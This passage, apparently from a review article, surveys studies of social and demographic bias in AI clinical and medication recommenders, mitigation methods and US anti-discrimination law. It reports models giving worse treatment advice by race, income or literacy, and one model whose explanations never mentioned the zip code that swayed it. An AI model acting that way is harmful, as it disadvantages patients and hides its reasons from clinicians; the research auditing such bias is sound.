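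The name is harder to defend as a reason for different advice. Liam and DeShawn had the same illness and Palo Alto address, and the prompt didn't mention either family's income. Yet the chatbots recommended a helper for DeShawn 18 percentage points more often. They apparently inferred a need from his name, although in this case the result was extra help. The evidence that the name also increased cost-related language is weaker. When the researchers averaged the 20 plans in each group to allow for their similarity, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.071).

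The chatbots had to include a specific treatment plan, but the researchers didn't score the drugs in it. The boy's inhaler wasn't controlling his asthma, so they could have counted how often each version led to a higher steroid dose or a second drug. Without that count, it's unclear whether the extra attention to cost came with cheaper or weaker treatment. The study also used only one case, so the results might differ for another illness.

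### Psychiatric drugs

Researchers have come closer to measuring drug choice in psychiatry. Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, gave ten cases to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Llama 3. Each case had one version that didn't indicate race, one that implied that the patient was African American and one that stated it. Experts rated the 120 answers for bias. The diagnoses changed little, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race.

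In a commentary for psychiatrists, Gershengoren (2025) reports in *Generative AI* that some language model answers left out medication when the case specified the patient's race. Others emphasized substance use or recommended guardianship, in which someone else makes decisions for the patient. If the clinical facts were the same, it is hard to see how any of these changes would serve the patient.

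The study is too small to show how often this happens. Gershengoren points out that it had only two cases per diagnosis and that each model answered each version once. Suppose a model omits an important drug from 20% of its answers, regardless of race. The chance that it includes the drug in the neutral version and omits it in the other is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Ten cases and four models give 40 such pairs, so about six would show this pattern by chance alone, and about six would show the reverse.

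A larger study of antidepressant recommendations varied how patients talked instead of their race. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that interviews a patient with depression and then recommends an antidepressant. The program that makes the recommendation was trained on the records of 58,446 Americans with depression. An LLM simulated the patients, whose medical histories came from the same records. Some had limited health literacy, meaning they had difficulty understanding and using medical information. Such a patient might mention "my morning pill for my nerves" instead of 20 mg of fluoxetine.

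The chatbot correctly identified 47.6% of medical facts on its first attempt when simulated patients had limited health literacy, compared with 81.9% when they were proficient. Its antidepressant recommendations were also less accurate for patients with limited literacy. The patients had expressed 96.6% of the facts accurately, so the chatbot failed to recognize most of the facts it missed even though they were in the conversation.

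This result suggests that social circumstances could affect a prescription without any stereotype about poor or uneducated people, because the recommendation program receives a less complete medical history. By the definition used here, the resulting change in drugs is unjustified, because a patient's vocabulary doesn't affect which antidepressant will work. A fairly simple remedy could be for the chatbot to ask for the name on the bottle or check the pharmacy record when a patient mentions a pill for nerves.

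The evidence has some weaknesses. The patients weren't real, and raters agreed less about the patients' health literacy than about their medical facts or behavior. The measure of success may also be socially biased. Shawon and colleagues counted an antidepressant as working if the patient took it for at least ten weeks without switching to another or adding one. The drug would count as having failed if a patient stopped after a month because he couldn't afford a refill. If such patients often took the same antidepressant, it would look less effective than it was.

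*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study of psychiatric recommendations, tested 41 models on 19 cases, each written in three versions, from the point of view of a clinician, a relative and the patient. The models answered an open question about treatment and four narrower ones, including one about medication, for a total of 35,055 answers. Many models gave clinicians the kind of advice a colleague might offer, but gave patients and relatives simpler and more cautious answers.

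This difference could particularly affect people who can't afford a doctor, since they may be more likely to ask a chatbot themselves. But the prompts differed in more than the role. In the depression case, the clinician's version names the diagnosis, while the patient's version is full of misspellings and never uses the medical term. The models could have responded to the role, the diagnosis or the spelling. Gourabathina and colleagues found that changes in a message's style alone can affect medical advice.

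When the researchers asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, the models more often suggested options they had rated as worse than neutral, usually with conditions attached. An audit of drug choice could therefore get different results from "What would you recommend?" and "Are there any medications you would recommend?" GPT-5.4's opioid decisions similarly changed when Roy and colleagues reversed the order of the guideline passages it received.

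### Tests and mental health referrals

Several of the largest studies mostly concern tests and referrals, so they provide little evidence about drugs. In its emergency study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, the Mount Sinai team gave nine models 1,000 cases with 32 patient backgrounds. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income patients. Some models also recommended mental health evaluations because of a patient's background rather than medical need.

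The same group worked with gastroenterologists on a similar study, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), which asked ten models four questions about 100 invented patients. None of the questions was about medication. Compared with the control version, the odds ratio for a mental health referral was 1.63 for Black unhoused patients, 1.49 for low-income patients and 1.48 for unemployed patients.

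In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested how twelve models handled patients who came to an emergency department with dizziness. The models recommended a mental health referral 7.7 percentage points less often for homeless patients than for the control, which suggests that LLMs don't always tend to attribute poor patients' symptoms to their mental health. They also recommended brain scans 4.0 points more often for low-income patients, whereas the earlier emergency study had found more scans for rich patients. Tessler and colleagues ran each version ten times, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

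The direction of a bias therefore seems to depend on the illness, the model or the wording of the question. A hospital can't assume that software that overtreats homeless patients for one complaint will do the same for another. Tessler and colleagues also found smaller gaps when the case included clearer diagnostic information. If this holds for drugs, the risk would be greatest when the right treatment is uncertain, which is also when a doctor is most likely to want advice.

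A model may also respond to a patient's likely income when the record contains only an address. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested three models, and all three sent patients to emergency care more often when the case stated that the patient was poor. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash did so when the only clue was a zip code. None of its 2,100 explanations for those cases mentioned income, cost or location, so a doctor reading them would have seen no sign that the zip code mattered.

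Some biases may appear only when patients compete for the same resource. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports that models gave low-income patients lower priority when the models had to choose between people, and links this to an assumption that poor patients won't follow treatment. Most prescriptions don't involve such a choice, but a drug shortage could require one.

### Which studies measured a drug choice

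The studies differ in whether they used real records and whether they examined the drugs themselves:

| Study | Cases | What changed | Drug choice measured? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Bala | Real side-effect reports | 25 personas | No | Large gaps, but with a leading prompt |
| Normand and colleagues | Real patient records | Ethnicity | Only as part of an overall score | No difference found |
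| Liu, Zheng and colleagues | Teaching cases | Income, education, insurance, sex, ethnicity | No | More referrals for uninsured patients, no difference in imaging |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | One invented case | Name and address | No | More cost language and offers of help |
| Bouguettaya and colleagues | Ten psychiatric cases | Race | Yes, within treatment plans | Worse plans for Black patients |
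| Shawon and colleagues | Simulated patients based on real records | Health literacy | Yes | Less accurate choices with limited literacy |
| Levartovsky and colleagues | Invented cases | 33 social and demographic labels | No | More mental health referrals for poor patients |
| Tessler and colleagues | Invented cases | 33 social and demographic labels | No | Fewer mental health referrals for homeless patients |

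The English study found no difference using real records, but it doesn't establish that such records protect against bias. It didn't test housing or income, and its overall scores could have hidden changes in the recommended drugs. Long, detailed records might still leave less room for a social label to affect the advice, which would fit the smaller gaps that Tessler and colleagues found in clearer cases. Testing this would require adding a line about housing or income to the same records and comparing the recommended drugs.

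None of the studies in the table reports which drugs patients gained or lost when only their housing, income or insurance changed. Researchers could start to fill this gap without running new models, by counting the drugs in the responses already collected. The Chinese responses include treatment steps for insured and uninsured patients, and the asthma plans include a treatment section.

The cases written by Flathers and colleagues, and their list of 139 psychiatric drugs, would be a good starting point for testing current models. Researchers could add one sentence about insurance to each case, as *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* did for emergency patients, and run both versions many times. Depression cases would be especially informative because several common antidepressants, including sertraline and fluoxetine, are cheap generics.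 Price would therefore be a poor explanation if the word "uninsured" made a model switch from sertraline to fluoxetine.

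## Methods for reducing leakage

Suppose a hospital finds that its software recommends glipizide instead of semaglutide when a patient is listed as uninsured, even if the patient can afford either drug. The hospital could remove insurance from the data, ask the developers to retrain the model, instruct the model to ignore insurance, or check each recommendation before a doctor sees it. Any of these might reduce leakage, but they might also stop the software from suggesting a cheaper drug to a patient who needs one.

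Most of the evidence comes from models that predict events, such as death or dropping out of treatment. The closest test on a drug decision is a study of one patient with epilepsy.

### Removing and adding social data

Deleting a social detail works well when the model has no other way to infer it, as in the emergency triage study by Wang, Wang and Yang. Real records contain proxies for these details, so deletion usually achieves less.

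In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) used data on 366,825 episodes of outpatient addiction treatment with methadone, buprenorphine or naltrexone in the US. Their models used 25 facts recorded at admission, including race, employment, education and housing, to predict whether a patient would drop out early and whether treatment would last more than 180 days. The models don't choose drugs, but a clinic might use them to decide who gets reminder calls, counseling or help with transport.

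Black patients dropped out early in 60% of episodes and White patients in 53%. The most accurate model exaggerated this difference. Among patients who didn't drop out, it wrongly predicted dropout for 56.9% of Black patients and 30.1% of White patients. Deleting race and retraining the model changed these rates to 47.5% and 31.9%, which narrowed the gap from 27 points to 16 with almost no loss of accuracy. More than half of the gap remained because other facts about the patients carried much of the same information as race.

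Deleting a variable such as race still requires a judgment about social causes. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, a 2026 paper on lung function tests, examines the reference values that doctors use to decide whether a patient's result is normal. It concludes that values that leave out race still contain assumptions about how social conditions affect the lungs.

Deletion can also remove facts that justify a different drug, such as that a man can spend only $25 a month or has no refrigerator.

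The opposite approach is to add social information so that a model can detect needs it would otherwise miss. HealthITAnalytics' *Using Social Determinants of Health Data in Machine Learning Reduced Bias* describes an early example from Northwestern Medicine. The best of five models for hospitalized heart failure patients underestimated the risks for women, Black patients and poorer patients. Adding 15 social measures, including scores for neighborhood deprivation, made the predictions fairer.

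In 2023, Yang and colleagues tried this on a larger scale with MIMIC-IV. They used zip codes to link 42,665 intensive care patients to county statistics on income, education, transport and other conditions. They then trained models with and without the county data to predict death in the hospital, death within a year and readmission within 30 days.

The new data didn't make the models better at ranking patients by risk. For readmission, the AUC was the same with and without the data, at 0.67 in one dataset and 0.60 in a second from more than 35 US hospitals. Some other measures changed. In one comparison, adding county data meant the model wrongly predicted death for 4% of survivors instead of 9%, but it also identified fewer of the patients who died.

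Yang and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that community data can make models fairer for specific groups. They examined all patients with diabetes and four subgroups: those who were Black, over 75, female or not English-speaking. Across 405 comparisons, adding the data significantly improved 19 results and significantly worsened 14, while chance alone would produce about 20 significant results in total. Patients over 75 benefited most, with five results improved and one worsened. For Black patients, seven results improved and seven worsened.

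County averages may be too crude, since a man in a shelter and a homeowner in the same county get the same figures. Yang and colleagues expected data about individual patients to work better, but the addiction models used each patient's employment, education and housing and still produced a large racial gap. More detailed social data may therefore improve predictions without making them fair.

Adding social data carries a further risk for drug recommendations, because a recommender trained on past prescriptions could use a housing field to copy how doctors treated homeless patients. It would be safer to add facts that bear directly on the prescription, such as what the patient can pay each month or whether they eat regularly, and to apply them through explicit rules.

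Hospitals also need social data to check a model for bias, even if the model never uses that data. Yang and colleagues found that their readmission model raised more false alarms for patients from areas with low incomes or many public transport users. A hospital that had deleted all social data from its records couldn't have made that comparison.

### Training with fairness constraints

Developers can also leave the data alone and change what the model learns from it. A simple method, called reweighing, makes some past cases count more than others:

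w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

Here a is the patient's group and y is the outcome, such as whether the patient received a drug. The weight for each combination of a and y is the frequency it would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. Suppose two groups are equal in size and need, and doctors prescribed a drug to 60% of group A and 42% of group B, or 51% overall. A patient in group B who received the drug gets a weight of 0.51/0.42, or 1.21, while one in group A gets 0.51/0.60, or 0.85. With these weights, both groups appear to have received the drug 51% of the time, so the model no longer learns that group B gets it less often.

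Reweighing is a good correction only if the groups had equal need. If doctors gave metformin to fewer Medicaid patients because more of them had severe kidney damage, reweighing would remove that difference too. A model with access to kidney results could still learn when to avoid metformin, but a model without them would lose useful information about which patients might have kidney damage.

Constrained training sets a limit on the gap between groups. The developers look for a model f that solves

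minimize L(f), subject to |g(f)| ≤ ε

L is the prediction error, g is the gap in the chosen error rate, and ε is the largest acceptable gap. If g is the difference in false alarm rates between Black and White patients and ε is 0.02, the two rates may differ by at most 2 percentage points.

Exponentiated gradient reduction is one way to reduce leakage. The program trains a model, measures the gap between groups and gives more weight to the cases whose errors widen it. It then trains another model with the new weights and measures the gap again. The method is named for its penalty, which grows exponentially as excess gaps accumulate. The final system keeps the models from all the rounds and picks one at random for each prediction.

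Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues tested both methods on addiction treatment, along with a third that leaves the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own cutoff. These are the results for predicting early dropout with their most accurate model:

| Method | False alarms, White | False alarms, Black | Dropouts identified, White | Dropouts identified, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.1% | 56.9% | 55.6% | 78.6% |
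| Reweighing | 33.7% | 36.9% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 49.9% | 54.2% | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| Separate cutoffs | 37.1% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 61.7% |

All three methods nearly closed the gap in false alarm rates between Black and White patients, but in different ways. Exponentiated gradient reduction did so mostly by raising the rate for White patients by 20 percentage points, while the rate for Black patients fell by less than 3. Reweighing prevented many false alarms for Black patients, but the model then missed 39% of the Black patients who dropped out, up from 21%.

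The better result depends on what the clinic does with an alarm. An unnecessary reminder call does little harm, so a clinic with enough staff might prefer the version that identifies three-quarters of dropouts in both groups. If an alarm requires patients to take their doses under closer supervision, raising the rate for White patients adds a new burden for them while easing the burden on almost nobody.

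A model can meet a constraint that equalizes error rates between groups by raising the lower rate, which could be dangerous with drugs. If it recommends unnecessary opioids to 10% of one group and 20% of another, it can satisfy the constraint by recommending them to 20% of both. Developers would have to limit each group's error rate as well as the gap between groups.

They would also need a trustworthy measure of error. In the addiction study, a prediction was wrong if the patient's recorded reason for leaving treatment contradicted it. For drug recommenders, the usual measure is agreement with past prescriptions, so equal error rates could preserve label bias.

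These methods also have practical problems. Picking a model at random means two patients with identical records could get different drugs. The researchers also couldn't use exponentiated gradient reduction with their neural network, the type of model behind many hospital-trained recommenders. Developers could instead add a penalty for group gaps to the training loss, much as they already do for drug interactions. Separate cutoffs require the software to know each patient's group, and they left a gap of 20 points in the neural network.

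The study corrected for race, ethnicity and age, but not for housing or employment, although the data included both. Homeless patients dropped out in 61% of episodes, compared with 54% for patients in independent housing. A model could exaggerate this difference, and a constraint on race would not rule out a large gap by housing.

Shang and colleagues' edge reweighting serves a similar purpose for graph models. For LLMs, Young and Matthews mention earlier work that used preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favor the better one. This training has the same difficulty, because someone must decide for each pair whether the social detail should have changed the recommended drug.

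### The Harvard epilepsy study

Most hospitals can't retrain a commercial LLM, but they can change its instructions. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) tested whether doing so reduces bias. They wrote two epilepsy cases, one about diagnosis and one about treatment, each with an affluent and a poor version of the patient. In November and December 2025, six models answered every version ten times with an added instruction and ten times without it, which gave 480 responses.

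The treatment case concerns a 25-year-old with epilepsy who had one major seizure in the past year despite taking the anti-seizure drug levetiracetam as prescribed. The examination, brain scan and recording of brain activity are normal. In the affluent version, the patient is a male investment banker from New York wearing a three-piece suit and a gold watch. In the poor version, the patient is an unemployed woman from Panama in dirty, tattered clothes. The question is whether to change the medication. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it recommended an adjustment, because the current treatment had failed to prevent a seizure.

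The added instruction asked the model to consider what it would recommend if the irrelevant facts were different, and to decide "after all irrelevant facts are removed". It didn't say which facts were irrelevant. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Affluent, no instruction | Poor, no instruction | Affluent, with instruction | Poor, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
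| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 0% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| All models | 63% | 38% | 67% | 58% |

The overall gap fell from 25 percentage points to 8. This average understates the differences within models because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. The average gap regardless of direction fell from 35 points to 12.

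The instruction had its most impressive effect on Gemini, which recommended an adjustment for the poor patient nine times out of ten with it and never without it. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Sonnet's gap between the two patients shrank from 80 points to 10, but partly because its advice for the affluent patient got worse. Grok and Kimi went from slightly favoring the poor patient to favoring the affluent one, though with ten answers per version, those reversals could easily be random. Both models were also usually wrong, so a hospital should reject them for inaccuracy before considering their bias.

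In the diagnosis case, a 32-year-old has had three episodes of collapse and shaking with loss of consciousness. The models correctly diagnosed epilepsy in 58% of answers when the patient was a male banker from Texas and in 13% when the patient was an undocumented woman from Mexico with dirty clothes and a bad smell. The instruction raised these figures to 68% and 42%. Gemini's accuracy rose from 70% for the man and 0% for the woman to 100% for both, but Sonnet's fell from 30% to 0% for the woman and stayed at 100% for the man. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a perfect record on treatment, missed the diagnosis every time for both patients, so it showed no gap between them even though both could have gone without the drug they needed.

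The study can't show that poverty caused the gaps, because sex, country of origin, job and clothing all changed together and there was no neutral version. Sex may also have been clinically relevant. Seizure-like episodes with a psychological cause are more common in women, which could have affected the diagnosis. Some epilepsy drugs can harm a fetus, so in the treatment case a doctor might reasonably choose a different drug for a 25-year-old woman. An instruction to ignore irrelevant facts doesn't specify whether sex is relevant, so the model has to determine that itself.

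There was only one treatment case, and the scoring didn't account for which drug the models suggested. The patient was already on the usual maximum dose of levetiracetam, so a change would probably mean adding or switching to another drug. The models could have recommended a newer drug for the banker and an older one for the unemployed woman and still scored 100% for both. The researchers also didn't compare their instruction with a neutral one, such as a request to check the answer carefully, so some of the benefit may have come from having the models recheck their answers.

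### Other instructions

Results for other instructions are mixed. Telling models to set aside stereotypes mostly backfired in the triage study by Wang, Wang and Yang. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked two models to reflect on biases that a user's characteristics might introduce. The number of significant differences between groups fell from 13 to 1 for political questions, but stayed at 10 for advice on benefits and at 12 for advice on salaries.

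An instruction can also narrow the gap between groups while changing the advice for everyone. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as loans and promotions, with and without the person's race and gender. Adding these details moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. Telling it to ignore race and gender reduced the differences between groups somewhat, but increased the distance from the answers it gave without those details to 4.64. Asking it to answer as if it didn't know the details increased the distance to 9.24.

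In a hospital, the equivalent would be a model that recommends the same drug to insured and uninsured patients, but not the drug it would choose without insurance information. This model would pass a test that only compared the two groups. Christian and Mazor's models are older than those in the epilepsy study and weren't answering medical questions, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models or on medical questions.

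A general request for fairness can introduce new errors. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) added a request for equity to medical questions and tested 47 models. Some then mentioned demographic characteristics that weren't in the question, and in a small share of cases they switched to a wrong answer. One model changed its diagnosis from one thyroid disease to another.

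Huang and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of the models that unkind notes had affected most, which reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. More reasoning can't be a complete solution, since the models in the epilepsy study were biased even at their highest reasoning settings. Huang and colleagues also had each model rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding. This worked less well, apparently because the models often failed to identify the unkind phrases that influenced them.

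Another option is to show the model examples of past cases. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) added past patients' cases to the prompt and made one model's predictions of death fairer and more accurate. In medication recommendation, these cases would include doctors' prescriptions, so the model could repeat any unequal treatment in them.

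Instructing a model to ignore social facts can remove justified adjustments. For example, the model may recommend semaglutide to an uninsured man who has said he can't pay for it. *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, by Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), tested ten models on situations where people should be treated differently and found that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire there.

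*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models fall back on treating everyone the same when they have to identify the relevant differences and make a decision at once. Separating the two steps improved results on four benchmarks. A drug recommender might avoid this problem if its prompt had it first list any facts that affect whether the patient can get, store or safely take a drug, and then choose a drug. The doctor could also check the list against the patient's record.

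### Checks on the recommendation

A hospital can leave the model unchanged and check its recommendations, for example against a clinical guideline. In the epilepsy treatment case, the rule could be that if a patient has a seizure despite taking the drug as prescribed, the answer must propose a change or explain why not. Checking this rule wouldn't require any information about the patient's clothes or job. Applied to the 120 answers without the added instruction, it would have caught 37 errors for the poor patient and 22 for the affluent one.

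Such rules work best when the guideline is clear, but guidelines often allow several drugs. For example, semaglutide and glipizide can both be acceptable for type 2 diabetes, so software that recommended semaglutide to insured patients and glipizide to uninsured ones might pass every time. A stricter rule that always required the medically preferred drug would prevent this, but it would also reject glipizide for a patient who can't afford anything else. The rule should therefore allow exceptions when the reason is documented.

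The other type of check runs the case again without the social details and compares the two recommendations. In this blind run, the model cannot use the details it supposedly ignored in the first. When Christian and Mazor showed their models the answer from a blind run, the models mostly adopted it, and the significant differences by race and gender disappeared.

The hospital's software should carry out the second run itself rather than leave it to the model. When Christian and Mazor let models decide when to consult a blind copy of themselves, GPT-4.1 did so in only 24% of cases, even when told to ignore race and gender. In a third of those cases, its query to the copy still included pronouns that revealed the person's gender. Medical records are harder to redact because the notes contain so many proxies for these traits.

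Random variation would also cause many false alarms. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured an 8.7% rate of change on identical records. At that rate, a single second run would flag about 87 of every 1,000 decisions even if social details had no effect. Setting the temperature to zero may not solve this, since Young and Matthews cite research in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of models with supposedly deterministic settings. The software could run each version ten times and flag only large differences, but this would multiply the computing cost by ten.

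Replacing the original recommendation with the blind one would be a mistake, because the blind run lacks facts that may affect the patient's safety. For a man who often misses meals, the blind run might choose glipizide when the full record would have led to a safer drug.

If the runs recommend different drugs, it would be better to let the doctor decide. The software could show both drugs and the fact in the record that justifies the change, such as the missed meals. If the only relevant entry is "uninsured", the software should prompt for what the patient can pay.

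Like any paired test, a second run can't detect a failure to adjust, such as when both runs recommend a drug the patient can't afford. To detect that, the software would have to compare the drug's price with what the patient can pay.

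## Effects on patients, clinicians' responsibility and the law

A biased recommendation affects a patient only if a doctor accepts it, a pharmacist fills the prescription and the patient takes the drug. The amount of harm then depends partly on how the software changed the treatment.

### Four kinds of harm

Undertreatment means that the software leaves out a useful drug, recommends a weaker one or suggests too low a dose. Doctors can easily miss it because it often causes no immediate symptoms. A woman whose blood pressure stays slightly too high may feel well, and if she has a stroke six years later, nobody is likely to connect it with the second blood pressure drug that the software didn't suggest.

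Overtreatment means an unnecessary drug or too high a dose. Side effects often appear within days or weeks, so the doctor has a better chance of noticing the mistake. Opioid dependence can develop more gradually, so the higher opioid rates for unhoused patients in the Mount Sinai tests are a concern even if each prescription looks reasonable.

Closer monitoring can make a drug harder to get even when the drug itself stays the same. Software might recommend urine tests or dispensing a week's supply at a time instead of a month's. This can protect a patient at real risk of overdose. For others, weekly dispensing means 52 trips to the pharmacy a year instead of 12, and someone paid by the hour may lose wages each time. Patients who miss a trip also miss doses, and their records may then describe them as noncompliant. An audit that only compares lists of drugs would not detect this harm.

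Even if a cheaper substitute works well, a patient who wasn't asked about it has lost the chance to decide whether the better drug was worth the money, or to find out whether he qualified for help with the cost.

### Whether clinicians correct biased advice

The clinician who signs a prescription is generally responsible for it, whatever the software recommended. Experiments suggest that clinicians are an unreliable safeguard against biased advice, although none of the main ones tested a drug recommendation that changed with a patient's housing or insurance.

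In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from deliberately biased models, one of which treated old age as a sign of pneumonia, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model barely helped; accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

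The form of a system's advice may matter more than an explanation of it. *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a man in a mental health crisis. Their unaided decisions did not differ significantly by the man's race or religion. When a biased model recommended an action, they became more likely to call the police for Black and Muslim men. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending an action, the bias had little effect. Drug software could similarly report that a patient often misses meals instead of just naming a drug, but this approach would need to be tested.

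Clinicians also accept good advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of either a White man or a Black woman with chest pain, then gave them access to GPT-4. The physicians' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman, and they were about equally willing to change their minds for either patient. The researchers didn't bias GPT-4's advice, so the study can't show whether physicians would have resisted bad advice.

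Reviewers correct software when their job requires it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments before Medicare pays for them. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians then approved 22 of every 38 requests that it had not, which raised the approval rate to 84%. The published figures don't show whether reviewers corrected errors equally often for rich and poor patients.

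Hospitals are better placed than individual doctors to detect bias, because a doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record which alerts clinicians override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. Sorting those records by patients' insurance would show whether doctors accept recommendations for cheaper drugs more readily when the patient is on Medicaid.

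### The missing evidence of harm

No published study appears to have shown that social bias in a drug recommender harmed real patients, partly because most of these systems are still used only in research.

The best-known example from actual use involves access to care, not drugs. KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026) interviews Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher who found that a widely used algorithm underestimated the health needs of Black patients. The algorithm predicted patients' costs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. A drug recommender could have the same form of label bias.

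Even substantial bias could cause harm that is very hard to detect. Suppose software wrongly withholds a diabetes drug from 8 of every 100 patients on Medicaid, and doctors accept 80% of its recommendations. About 6 in 100 then go without the drug. If the drug prevents one heart attack or stroke for every 50 people who take it over several years, the bias causes about 13 extra events per 10,000 patients. If about 10% of patients would have had such an event anyway, a trial comparing the software with an unbiased version would need more than 800,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

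Researchers can't wait for proof of injury before correcting a biased recommender. A study measuring which prescriptions doctors changed because of the software would need far fewer patients than one measuring injuries. Existing evidence on the drugs could then help estimate the harm.

### Feedback into later training data

A biased recommendation can also affect future patients, because the resulting prescription may become training data for the next version of the software. A simple hypothetical model shows how this feedback could widen or narrow a gap in treatment.

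Suppose two groups have the same need for a drug. Doctors deciding alone prescribe it to one group h percentage points more often than to the other. They accept a share a of the software's recommendations and decide the remaining cases alone. The software multiplies the gap in its training data by m, so it exaggerates the gap if m is above 1 and reduces it if m is below 1. If g is the gap in the current records, the gap in the next set of records is

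g(next) = a × m × g + (1 − a) × h

The first part comes from accepted recommendations and the second from doctors' own decisions. The gap stops changing when g(next) equals g, which happens at

g = (1 − a)h / (1 − am)

Take h = 5 points and a = 0.8, and suppose developers retrain the software each time on the newest records:

| How the software changes the gap | After the first version | After the fifth version | Long run |
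|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces it by 10% (m = 0.9) | 4.6 points | 3.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Copies it (m = 1) | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Enlarges it by 10% (m = 1.1) | 5.4 points | 6.6 points | 8.3 points |

A 10% exaggeration eventually makes the gap two-thirds larger, because each version learns from the previous one's effects. But the first version adds only 0.4 points, so a hospital that checked the software just once might conclude that it made almost no difference.

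The gap settles only if am is below 1, which at 80% acceptance means m must be below 1.25. Above that, the gap keeps growing until it reaches a practical limit, such as everyone in one group getting the drug. This could happen in reality. In the earlier example with a cutoff of 0.50, a model that knew only patients' insurance turned an 18-point gap into a 60-point one, so m was about 3.3. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, a 10-point gap shrank to about 3 points, so m was about 0.3. If m stayed at that value, a 5-point gap would eventually fall to 1.3 points.

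Software that only copies past decisions can still do harm by slowing reform. Suppose doctors stop treating the groups differently when they decide alone, so h falls to 0. With a = 0.8 and m = 1, three rounds of retraining reduce the gap from 5 points to 4, then 3.2, then 2.6, which is still about half its original size.

These results assume that patients' needs and m stay constant, that doctors accept recommendations equally often for both groups, and that using the software doesn't affect the decisions doctors make without it. But a doctor who often sees weaker drugs recommended for poor patients might start choosing them unprompted, which would raise h. Retraining on a mixture of old and new records would usually slow the changes. Nobody seems to have measured a and m together for a working drug recommender, so the model can't predict the size of a real gap.

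### US discrimination law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law, bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this ban to software in its rule *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024). The rule covers "patient care decision support tools", which include any tool, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions, such as a medication recommendation system.

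The duty falls mainly on those who use the software. Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024) explains that the rule applies to organizations that receive HHS funding directly or indirectly, including providers paid by Medicare. The requirements for decision support tools took effect on May 1, 2025. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that those tools lead to discrimination. HHS decides case by case whether a provider has done enough. It considers the provider's resources and the tool's complexity, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

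A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, which do not include the provision on decision support tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

Income, housing and insurance are not protected traits under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. If software recommends a weaker drug because a patient is homeless, that alone does not violate the statute. It might if the housing entry was a proxy for a protected trait, such as disability. Bias based on a patient's language is more clearly covered, because HHS treats discrimination against people with limited English proficiency as a form of national origin discrimination.

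The duty to look for risky tools has a similar gap. A hospital could leave a tool off its list because the tool uses zip codes and insurance but no direct measure of race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but nothing would prompt the hospital to test the tool.

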